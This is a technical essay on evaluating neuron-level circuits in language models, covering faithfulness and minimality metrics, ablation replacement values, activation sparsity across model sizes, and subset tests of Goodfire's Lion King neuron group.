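A set of neurons may need only one of several duplicates to score well on faithfulness, but it needs all of them to score well on completeness, because any duplicate left out of the set keeps the behaviour going when the set is ablated. A selection rule that skips duplicates will therefore tend to do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness.

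Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, added a third criterion, minimality, which requires every member of the set to matter. Ablating each member on its own would be the obvious test, but two working duplicates would both fail it. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the experimenter to ablate some other members first. With F for performance, a neuron v passes if there is some group K of other members for which

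|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. (The main text of the paper prints a slightly different formula, but this is the one they plotted.)

The earlier three-neuron example shows the conflict. Performance is the number of bits left in the output, and ablating a neuron sets it to zero.

| How the network gets A | Selected set | Faithfulness | Completeness | Loss from ablating n1 alone | Largest loss from n1 after ablating others |
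|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of n1 and n2 | n1, n3 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Larger of n1 and n2 | n1, n2, n3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| n2 only | n2, n3 | 1 | 0 | n1 not in set | n1 not in set |
| n2 only | n1, n2, n3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the simple test would remove n1 or n2 as unnecessary, leaving an incomplete set like the one in the first row. Wang and colleagues' version keeps both. In the last row, their version correctly rejects n1, which the network ignores, while faithfulness and completeness are perfect with or without it. Those two scores alone therefore can't establish non-redundancy, and only the preference for small sets discourages a researcher from including idle neurons.

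Wang and colleagues also had a stricter definition of completeness, under which the set and the whole model must perform similarly after the ablation of any group K from the set:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K ⊆ C

Faithfulness covers the case where K is empty, and the completeness score above covers the case where K is all of C. A set of 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰ other subsets.

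Those other subsets can matter. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses the name that ends a sentence. For example, if Mary and John have gone to a shop and John hands somebody a drink, the last word should be "Mary". They found 26 attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that together reproduced 87% of Mary's lead over John. This circuit differed little from the full model when K was chosen at random or was a whole group of similar heads. However, a greedy search found a K for which the difference reached 87% of the original lead. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed only about 1%.

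Arora and colleagues used the two simpler scores, so their results don't show whether each selected neuron matters or whether the set behaves like the model after partial damage.

### About 200 neurons

Earlier results suggested that neurons were a poor choice for this task. Marks and colleagues compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, in two smaller models.

| Model | Units | Approximate number | Behaviour reproduced |
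|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Neurons | 1,500 | Half |
| Pythia-70M | Autoencoder features | 100 | Most |
| Gemma-2-2B | Neurons | 50,000 | Half |
| Gemma-2-2B | Autoencoder features | 500 | Most |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Arora and colleagues) | MLP neurons, chosen with RelP | 200 | Nearly all |

But the "neurons" in the first and third rows are positions in the outputs of MLP blocks, attention layers and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units before the down projection. This change alone made the sets about 100 times smaller, with integrated gradients as the scoring method in both cases. They found a similar reduction in Gemma-2-2B.

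The likely reason is that the down projection spreads each hidden unit's contribution across all 4,096 positions of Llama's residual stream. Preserving one unit's contribution could therefore require keeping thousands of output positions. Hidden units also had more extreme scores than output positions did, which fits this explanation.

With integrated gradients, the sets of hidden units still had to be somewhat larger than the sets of autoencoder features. RelP closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The change of units was probably necessary too, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to Pythia-70M with the same kind of units as Marks and colleagues and still needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of the behaviour.

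If anything, the comparison with autoencoders is biased in their favour. An autoencoder doesn't reproduce a layer's activations exactly, and the experimenters could include the whole leftover error as a single unit, even though it is a list of thousands of numbers with no interpretation. In the experiments by Marks and colleagues, removing the error units from the residual stream severely disrupted the models.

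Two other studies also suggest that neurons are more useful for explaining models than their reputation implies. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are learned replacements for MLP blocks. Many of their features had nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights as a single neuron, and in late layers such features accounted for over half of the activations. In the *MIB* benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a hidden vector that represent a given concept, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Autoencoder features did no better than the vector's ordinary dimensions.

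Arora and colleagues also examined a set of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject, many of the leading neurons were in the middle layers and responded to grammatical number. For example, neuron 4,140 of layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the leading neurons were mostly in the final layers and related to the form of the upcoming verb. For example, neuron 10,537 of layer 29 is active just before forms of "to be", also across languages.

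Such a set may omit the start of the process. Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of their tests because early layers mostly handle particular words, and the test sentences contain different ones. Arora and colleagues built on that code, and the leading neurons they list for these sentences are all in layer 12 or later (counting from 0). The list may therefore explain how the model carries plurality from "secretaries" to the verb, but not how it first recognised the word as plural.

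A set of neurons also doesn't show how its members affect one another. To find the connections, Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections per sentence. Keeping about a tenth of these connections preserved over 80% of the behaviour.

### Without matched pairs

Most behaviours don't have ready-made pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the selection using only the original sentences, replacing v(x′) with zero. This makes a neuron's RelP score its activation multiplied by its coefficient. Hidden units again needed much smaller sets than the alternatives, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results also held when the test used zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

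However, unpaired scoring can give a high score to a neuron that has the same activation on every input, even though such a neuron carries no information about the input. Paired scoring gives it 0, since v(x) − v(x′) = 0. Arora and colleagues encountered this problem in their next experiment and had to exclude 12 always-active neurons by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

That experiment used unpaired RelP to trace a two-step inference in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One of its 50 questions was "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. The experiment measured the sum of the five highest logits and selected only neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of it.

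This gave 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to pick out 23 of them and sort these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same six groups in a different model, using learned features.

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4, a technique called steering. Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

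An effect this specific is hard to explain unless these neurons help to represent Texas. The other results are less conclusive, because the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, and reversing and quadrupling an activation may push the network into a state it never normally enters. The 23 neurons are also a hand-picked tenth of the list. Steering shows that they can redirect the answer, but not that they are enough to produce it.

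A test on a single neuron is more convincing. Neuron 8,079 of layer 23 had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore influences the second step of the inference for many states, within a much narrower range of activations. A comparison with equally active neurons from the same layer would show how unusual this effect is.

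### The replacement value

The number of neurons in a sufficient set depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the others. In the agreement experiment, mean ablation preserves what the test sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the subject's number. Zero ablation would remove this shared information, so the set would also need neurons that lead the model to produce a verb. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* makes the same point about the sentences with Mary and John, and concludes that the task and the ablation method are inseparable.

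In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose a principled choice. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to study, but it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value a that minimises the average of L(M(x with v = a), M(x))

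where L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several constants, and a random draw does the average of their damage, which can't be less than the damage from the best one.

Li and Janson compared the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage researchers had measured with those methods therefore came from the replacement value, not from the missing information.

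Small circuits look better under optimal ablation than under mean ablation. With 1,000 connections kept, the remaining error was 62% lower. Part of the reason may be that optimal ablation fits its constants to the task. If every test sentence had a plural subject, well-chosen constants could produce the plural verb without any selected neurons. A balanced set of singular and plural sentences prevents this particular shortcut.

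Optimal ablation also hides some dependence on duplicate neurons. Suppose a network computes A as the smaller of n1 and n2. Zeroing n1 destroys A, but replacing n1 with its optimal constant, 1, lets n2 determine the output as before. Li and Janson define a component's importance by how well the model could do without it, so by their standard n1 is dispensable. But an account of which neurons the model used on this input would still have to include both.

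### What the benchmark adds

*MIB* fixes some of these choices so that researchers can compare methods. It supplies a partner for each input, replaces ablated activations with those from the partner, and keeps a private test set. Mueller and colleagues also measure faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, instead of at one size that the researcher has chosen. If k is the share of connections kept, the two summary scores are

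CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR rewards high performance, while CMD measures distance from the model's actual behaviour, so a lower CMD is better. They differ because faithfulness can exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that this happens when the ablated neurons would on balance have suppressed the behaviour. For example, if eight neurons each add 1 to the correct answer's lead and three others each subtract 1, the full model has a lead of 5, but the eight supporting neurons alone have a lead of 8 and a faithfulness of 1.6. This scores higher than a perfect copy on CPR but counts as an error of 0.6 on CMD. CMD is the better measure for explaining what a model does, because the three opposing neurons are part of how it reached its answer.

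The results also show how much a ranking depends on the ablation method. For the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, a gradient method had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the partner sentences to score connections, but 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues point out that the first version had an advantage because it matched the test. Measuring the exact effect of each connection didn't always give the best results, partly because the effects of ablating connections separately may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

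Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method on this benchmark, which slightly overstates its results. On Llama 3.1, its average CMD was 0.08, the same as a plain gradient method's, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. RelP was first or tied for first on three of the five tasks. In this comparison, the benchmark scores connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the results provide little evidence about which method is best for choosing individual neurons.

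### What an average can hide

Faithfulness is a ratio of averages, so errors on different sentences can cancel. Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 on all 40 test sentences in the full model, and has no lead when every candidate neuron is ablated. A selected set that gives a lead of 9 on half of the sentences and −1 on the other half has an average lead of 4 and so a faithfulness of 1, even though the wrong verb is ahead on half of the sentences. There is no sign that this happens with the 200 neurons, but the average can't rule it out. It would help to also report the share of sentences on which the set keeps the correct verb ahead.

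Averaging during selection causes a different problem, because a neuron that is essential for a few inputs may have a low score overall. Arora and colleagues found examples when they traced additions of two numbers below 100. Neuron 11,237 of layer 28 had an average attribution of 3.67% when the sum ended in 2, and 0.00% otherwise. Sums ending in 2 make up a tenth of the 10,000 problems, so the neuron's average across all of them is about 0.37%. A list based on averages might leave it out, and an explanation of 25 + 17 = 42 would then lack one of its main neurons. The same list would contain neurons for other final digits that contribute almost nothing to this sum.

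A set chosen on one kind of sentence may also fail on a close variant. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 with sentences like the one about Mary and John. A circuit with 5% of the connections, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 when they contained filler text and −0.62 when they mentioned a third person. This circuit was already poor on two-person sentences, so the example doesn't show that good circuits fail to transfer, but it is a reason to test an explanation on variants before applying it to a new sentence.

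A high score for 200 neurons also doesn't confirm their ranking. Faithfulness and completeness depend only on which neurons are in the set, so reversing the order of the list would leave both unchanged. Scores for smaller sets give some information about the order, but how much each neuron adds to the score depends on which neurons came before it. Shapley values were meant to solve this problem.

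## Keeping only the strongest neurons: how many a language model needs

Keeping the neurons with the strongest activations takes the least compute of any way to choose neurons, and it requires no gradients, labels or second input. This rule was the weak baseline in the work on knowledge neurons, where it chose only about four neurons per fact. It does much better if the experimenter keeps hundreds of neurons in every layer, chooses them separately for each token, and checks only whether the model still predicts ordinary text well.

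Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a follow-up study by inneratom-ai (2026), describes the rule in more detail. In each layer, the rule keeps the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. It does not apply to an additional "shared" expert that processes every token.

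The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss was 2 before the ablation, it is 2.058 afterwards, and the geometric mean of p falls from 13.5% to 12.8%.

### Strength in a gated neuron

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that most recent language models use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, the gate g and the up-projection u, and its activation is

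a = u · SiLU(g), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a ranking by strength uses its absolute value. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

| Gate g | Up-projection u | SiLU(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
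| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.8 |

SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate is nearly always weak. With a gate of −1, a neuron would need an up-projection of about −44 to reach 11.8.

A neuron's contribution depends on both the strength of its activation and the fixed vector that the activation multiplies. A neuron with an activation of 0.8 and an output vector of length 10 adds more than one with an activation of 4 and a vector of length 1. Later layers may also respond to one of these vectors and not the other. Unlike activation strength, an attribution score accounts for both the vector's length and its effect on later layers.

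Still, it makes sense that the rule works fairly well. Replacing a number near zero with zero changes little, and many small changes partly cancel. If each of the 3,776 discarded neurons in a layer added a vector of length 0.01 in an unrelated direction, their sum would have a length of about 0.6, compared with 37.8 if all the vectors pointed the same way. The small rise in loss suggests that on most tokens the weak contributions don't add up in a direction that affects the prediction much.

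Like other tests of sufficiency, this one can't detect strong neurons that later layers ignore.

### Double-negative activations

The average loss understates the damage to reasoning. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning by putting back what they call double-negative activations. The term seems to refer to the last row of the table, where the gate and the up-projection are both negative and their product is a small positive number. Selecting by strength discards nearly all such activations, regardless of how useful they are.

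Reasoning is probably more sensitive than ordinary prediction to the loss of weak activations, because one error can make every later step wrong. Suppose a solution takes 200 tokens, and the ablation has an independent 1% chance of causing a fatal error at each token. Only about 13% of solutions would avoid such an error, even though the model would do as well as before on 99% of tokens.

That doesn't explain why the double-negative activations in particular should help. If a neuron's strong activations are positive, a double-negative activation adds a little of the same vector, so many of them together might supply weak evidence that the model needs. This can't be true of every neuron, because the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name when its activation is negative. Shone and Dunlap report that only its negative activations occur with the gate open, so any positive activation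 is a double negative and pushes slightly away from "John".

The activations in the third row of the table could serve as a control, because they are equally weak but have the opposite sign. If restoring the same number of them helped reasoning just as much, the benefit would come from having more neurons rather than from anything specific to double negatives.

### A smaller share but a larger number

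All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. To find out how they change with model size, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through all the neurons.

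In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it still needed about 20 times as many (36 × 21.5/37.9).

| Dense family | Range of sizes | Neurons kept per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
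| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

The total rises aren't directly comparable, because the Gemma 3 models span a hundredfold range of sizes and the Granite models only a fourfold range. The last column corrects for this using the sizes in the models' names, and the families still differ a good deal.

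The number of neurons needed may rise partly because the budget is stricter for larger models. They usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. For example, a loss of 3 can rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2 can rise by only 0.058. The share of neurons needed falls despite this stricter limit, which makes the fall more impressive.

Szatkowski and colleagues had already found this trend in the share with a different measure. They kept the smallest set of neurons whose absolute activations add up to at least a fraction p of the layer's total, rather than a fixed number of neurons. With activations of 6, −3, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and p = 0.9, this rule keeps the first two. They then measured the largest share of activations they could set to zero while a model retained 99% of its accuracy on a set of tasks. This share tended to rise with model size in Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen.

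Goodfire's result and inneratom-ai's are compatible and address different questions. Averaged over a text, the share of neurons kept on a token equals the share of tokens on which the rule keeps a neuron. A low share therefore helps anyone who wants to describe what a neuron does. In the Qwen model, a description of roughly the strongest 8% of a neuron's activations on tokens that reach its expert covers most of what the model needs from that neuron. This supports the programme of Tigges and colleagues, and of Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay that their study accompanies. Showing that the strong activations have a single meaning requires separate evidence.

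A list of 286,000 neurons is too long to explain a prediction, even if each neuron has a clear description. Reproducing subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B took only 200 neurons because that test was easier. Those neurons only had to preserve the contrast between two verb forms, with the other neurons held at their averages. The strongest neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on any text, with the others set to zero.

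### Mixture-of-experts models

The 7.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B excludes the shared expert, whose neurons all stay on. When inneratom-ai included them, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the neurons. This agrees with a shared expert of 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) = 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared neurons together with the rest, keeping 12% of all neurons was enough to stay within the same budget, which is still more than 7.8% but shows that the original rule kept some shared neurons unnecessarily.

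Granite's 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model also needed more neurons than its 1-billion-parameter one, mainly because the larger model has more layers.

Expert neurons can look selective because the router limits which tokens they receive. For example, an expert that receives only punctuation will have neurons that respond only to punctuation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used probes limited to a few neurons and found that expert neurons respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models do. The gap was wider in models whose routers pick a smaller share of the experts. In inneratom-ai's tests, expert neurons also looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens in two models with one from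 k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens first.

This criticism may not apply to Goodfire's model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The choice of expert in that model depends much less on which token is being processed, and inneratom-ai has not yet repeated the k-means test on it.

### Abilities that average loss can miss

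A model can lose an ability completely while its average loss rises only slightly. Suppose the average loss is 2 and the ablation affects only the 1% of tokens that require a calculation. If the average rises by 2.9%, the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8, enough to reduce the probability of a correct digit from 90% to 0.3%.

Loss on an existing text also can't show how errors build up, because the model predicts each token from the correct text before it. When the model writes its own text, a mistake becomes part of the input. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) reports an extreme case with TEAL, a method that saves computation by zeroing weak activations. At a target of 50% zeros, 96.8% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to a set of mathematics problems degenerated into repetition. In one, the model reached the correct value but never gave it as its answer, and repeated a fragment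 until it hit the length limit. TEAL zeroes the inputs to a layer's weight matrices and not just its hidden units, so the percentage doesn't apply to Goodfire's rule, though a model pruned by that rule might fail in the same way.

Studies that delete weights permanently show a similar gap between prediction and reasoning:

- *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) removed 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.6% to 28.1%, while recall of facts declined more gradually. The model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but left out a step.
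- *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways to remove 20% of the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method with the lower perplexity (8.7 against 9.6) got only 43.9% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge right, against 70.8% for the other. On GSM8K, though, it did better, with 72.1% against 65.4%, so neither method preserved reasoning in general.

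The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. According to *Prox* (2026), Gemma-3-12B keeps about 99% of its average accuracy on a set of tasks when 78.8% of its activations are zero, even though sparsification greatly raises its perplexity. Many such tasks are multiple-choice, so the model only has to score the right option above the others.

The share of neurons a language model can do without depends on the task. Szatkowski and colleagues measured this in LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked text over several passes. The share of hidden units they could zero while keeping 99% of the accuracy ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, to 83% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

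The same problem is worse for rare inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to interpret models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test documents matters a great deal. The post lists several kinds of text that such methods should be tested on, including patterns a model must learn from the prompt, strings of nonsense, tokens that make models behave strangely, and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). These are so uncommon in a sample of ordinary text that a method could fail on all of them and the average would hardly change.

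The objection doesn't show that the strongest neurons would fail on such inputs. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) offers some evidence that sparsity shifts with the input. It reports that harder mathematics problems produced sparser activity in a model's last hidden states, along with lower accuracy. But those measurements come from the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The selection rule needs no training, so researchers could apply it to a collection of jailbreaks and check whether the model still responds in the same way.

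### Looking for sets that recur

Choosing neurons separately for each token also limits what the result can explain, because a different list for every token is closer to a compressed record of the computation than to an explanation of it. If the same small groups of neurons recurred across tokens, the explanation would be shorter, since a reader would need to learn only once what each group does.

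Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). They scored neurons by attribution instead of strength, multiplying each activation by the gradient of the top prediction's log probability. For each of 10 million prompts, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer at the last token. They then linked neurons that appeared together far more often than expected from their separate frequencies, and clustered the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons.

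A group counted as explaining a new prompt if it passed three tests in at least one layer. Zeroing the group and zeroing the whole layer each had to change the prediction substantially, and zeroing the rest of the layer had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged. A few neurons that score highly on most kinds of text stayed on in all three tests. At least one group passed on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Because the other layers stayed intact, a group that passes explains the prediction only partially.

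One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". The predictions changed very little when they kept only these six neurons and four others that are always on, out of 86,016 in the six layers. The median Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.053, compared with 4.99 when they zeroed only the six.

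The six neurons partly duplicate one another. Zeroing any one of them, including the one that did best when kept alone, had almost no effect. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, zeroing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

These groups mostly handle common, simple jobs. An automated classification put 42% of them under common phrases and only 3.7% under retrieval and computation. Retrieval and computation is the class closest to the question about *The Lion King* that Goodfire used to demonstrate its approach.

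## The Lion King question: testing every subset of twelve neurons

Goodfire's demonstration uses a riddle about the Pride Lands, the kingdom in the film *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, who killed the hero's father, and the intermediate step is the hero, Simba. Cammarata used this example in the October 2026 essay to illustrate how groups of neurons can explain an answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B normally answers "Scar". Without a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, it answers "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24, compared with 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers.

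So the group matters more than a typical group of its size. But the model may not need all 18 neurons, and other neurons might have done just as well. The group might also support answers in general rather than anything specific to *The Lion King*. According to Yavuz, the public write-up doesn't explain how Goodfire settled on 18 neurons or how it removed them.

A neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately, are its two "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer these questions, because a neuron can respond clearly to lions without affecting the model's answer.

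Qwen3-32B was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons in four smaller models. The results are not direct evidence about Goodfire's 18 neurons. But a group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to measure them all, compared with 262,144 for a group of 18.

### Choosing and measuring the subsets

The measured output is the margin m, which is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of one chosen alternative. For a set S of neurons, the effect of an intervention is

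Δ(S) = m₀ − m(S)

where m₀ is the margin in the intact model and m(S) is the margin after the intervention on S. If Δ/m₀ is 0.27, the margin has fallen by 27%. If it is above 1, the model now prefers the alternative, which Yavuz calls a flip. All interventions act at the last token of the prompt, so the experiment can't find neurons that do their work earlier, for example at the word "Lion".

Yavuz chose the 12 neurons in three steps:

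1. Rank all neurons in the relevant layers by a gradient-based attribution score.
2. Intervene on single neurons and measure the real effect. The first study did this for every neuron in two layers, and the second for the 300 neurons with the highest scores.
3. Keep the six neurons with the largest measured effects, then add the next six by attribution score.

The last six can include neurons with weak measured effects. But the attribution score also estimates what a neuron does alone, so the procedure can still miss neurons that matter only in combination, as Yavuz acknowledges.

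Measuring every subset shows whether the effects of single neurons add up. If the effect of two neurons together equals the sum of their separate effects, the interaction between them, calculated as in the Shapley example, is 0. The measurements also show which sets are minimal. A set is minimal if it reaches a chosen threshold, such as a flip, but none of its smaller subsets does. If two minimal sets share no neurons, either could replace the other.

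The number of such alternatives depends heavily on the margin. Suppose four neurons lower the margin by 3, 2.5, 2.2 and 2, and their effects add. If the margin m₀ is 4, any two of them flip the answer, since even the weakest pair lowers it by 4.2. The first two and the last two are therefore disjoint alternatives. If m₀ is 6, no pair is enough, because the strongest lowers it by only 5.5. Any three are enough, but two sets of three chosen from four neurons always overlap, so no two are disjoint.

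### Twelve neurons that pass the usual checks

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected neurons by the effect of zeroing them, then tried other replacement values.

| Neurons | Replacement value | Fall in the margin (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 selected | Zero | 27% |
| 12 random | Zero | 0% |
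| 12 selected | Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| 12 selected | Value from another question, same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 selected | Value from another question, other correct letter | −1% |

The first two rows look like a success, and other common checks also gave good results. The single-neuron effects predicted the effects of larger subsets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably. The subsets with the largest effects on one phrasing of a question also had the largest effects on other phrasings, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. A group chosen using the original questions also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

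The last three rows show that the neurons have almost the same activations on every question, which those checks missed. The activations had a typical size of 2.53, but each typically differed from its average on other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing the neurons therefore removes a nearly constant signal, as with the neuron in the earlier example whose activation is always 5.

Neuron 692 of layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. A constant signal can't indicate whether A or B is correct, so later layers must combine this neuron's signal with information from elsewhere. The signal might, for example, make the model more decisive whichever option it prefers. The model relies on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about Paris.

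This changes how to read the transfer results, because a group of neurons that explains an answer should have the same effect when the question is reworded, but not when the question is about a different country.

Yavuz recommends a content-matched control, which keeps the selected neurons but gives them activations from a similar input with different content. A random-neuron control can only rule out the possibility that any 12 neurons would have the effect, so it leaves open whether the selected neurons support every answer equally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives.

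The content-matched control is limited too, because all the questions were about capitals and had the same format. Swapping activations between them preserves whatever they have in common, so the 12 neurons could still help the model recognise that it should name a capital.

### From Scar to Simba

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, called chains, in which the intermediate answer is a tempting wrong answer. One asks "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Another asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, so the intermediate answer is France and the final one is Paris.

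The three models could answer nearly all of the individual steps but only about half of the combined questions. Yavuz kept the chains where a model answered both steps and the combined question correctly with a margin of at least 1, then patched 12 neurons with their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
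|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips, 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answer begins with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flips, 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median Δ/m₀, patched from the chain's own first step | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median Δ/m₀, patched from a different chain's combined question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Patching raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7, so it did more than damage the correct answer. However, activations from an unrelated chain had roughly half the effect (last row), and that part is disruption that doesn't depend on inserting "Simba". Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer.

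The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses these neurons to get from Simba to Scar. At the last token of the first-step question, the model is about to write "Simba". Some of the selected neurons may promote that word, much as the "John" neuron promotes "John", and copying their activations would insert the answer directly. Patching in activations from a question with a third answer, such as the name of Simba's mother, would show whether the group transfers the source prompt's answer, whatever it is.

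Goodfire removed its neurons instead of patching them, so Yavuz's zeroing results are a closer comparison. For this test Yavuz chose a separate group of 12 neurons for each chain. Zeroing them made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba" to the *Lion King* question and begin its response with the intermediate answer in 6 of the 11 chains.

But intact models also typically give the intermediate answer when they fail a two-step question, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. "Simba" may therefore be what a model tends to say when the second step fails for any reason. This makes the change from "Scar" to "Simba", the most striking part of Goodfire's demonstration, weaker evidence that the removed neurons had a specific job. A better control would remove 18 neurons that matter equally for an unrelated riddle.

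### How many of the twelve are needed

In all 28 chains where the full group flipped the answer, a smaller subset also flipped it. For the *Lion King* chain, the smallest such subset had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Across all the flipped chains, the median size of the smallest subset was 4 in Qwen and 2 in both Llama and Gemma. A single neuron flipped the answer in eight chains.

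These figures are for the best subset of each size, not a typical one. There are 495 ways to choose four neurons from a group of 12, and Yavuz found that the effect depended a good deal on which neurons were chosen. The effect grew smoothly as neurons were added, with no sudden jump when a particular combination was completed.

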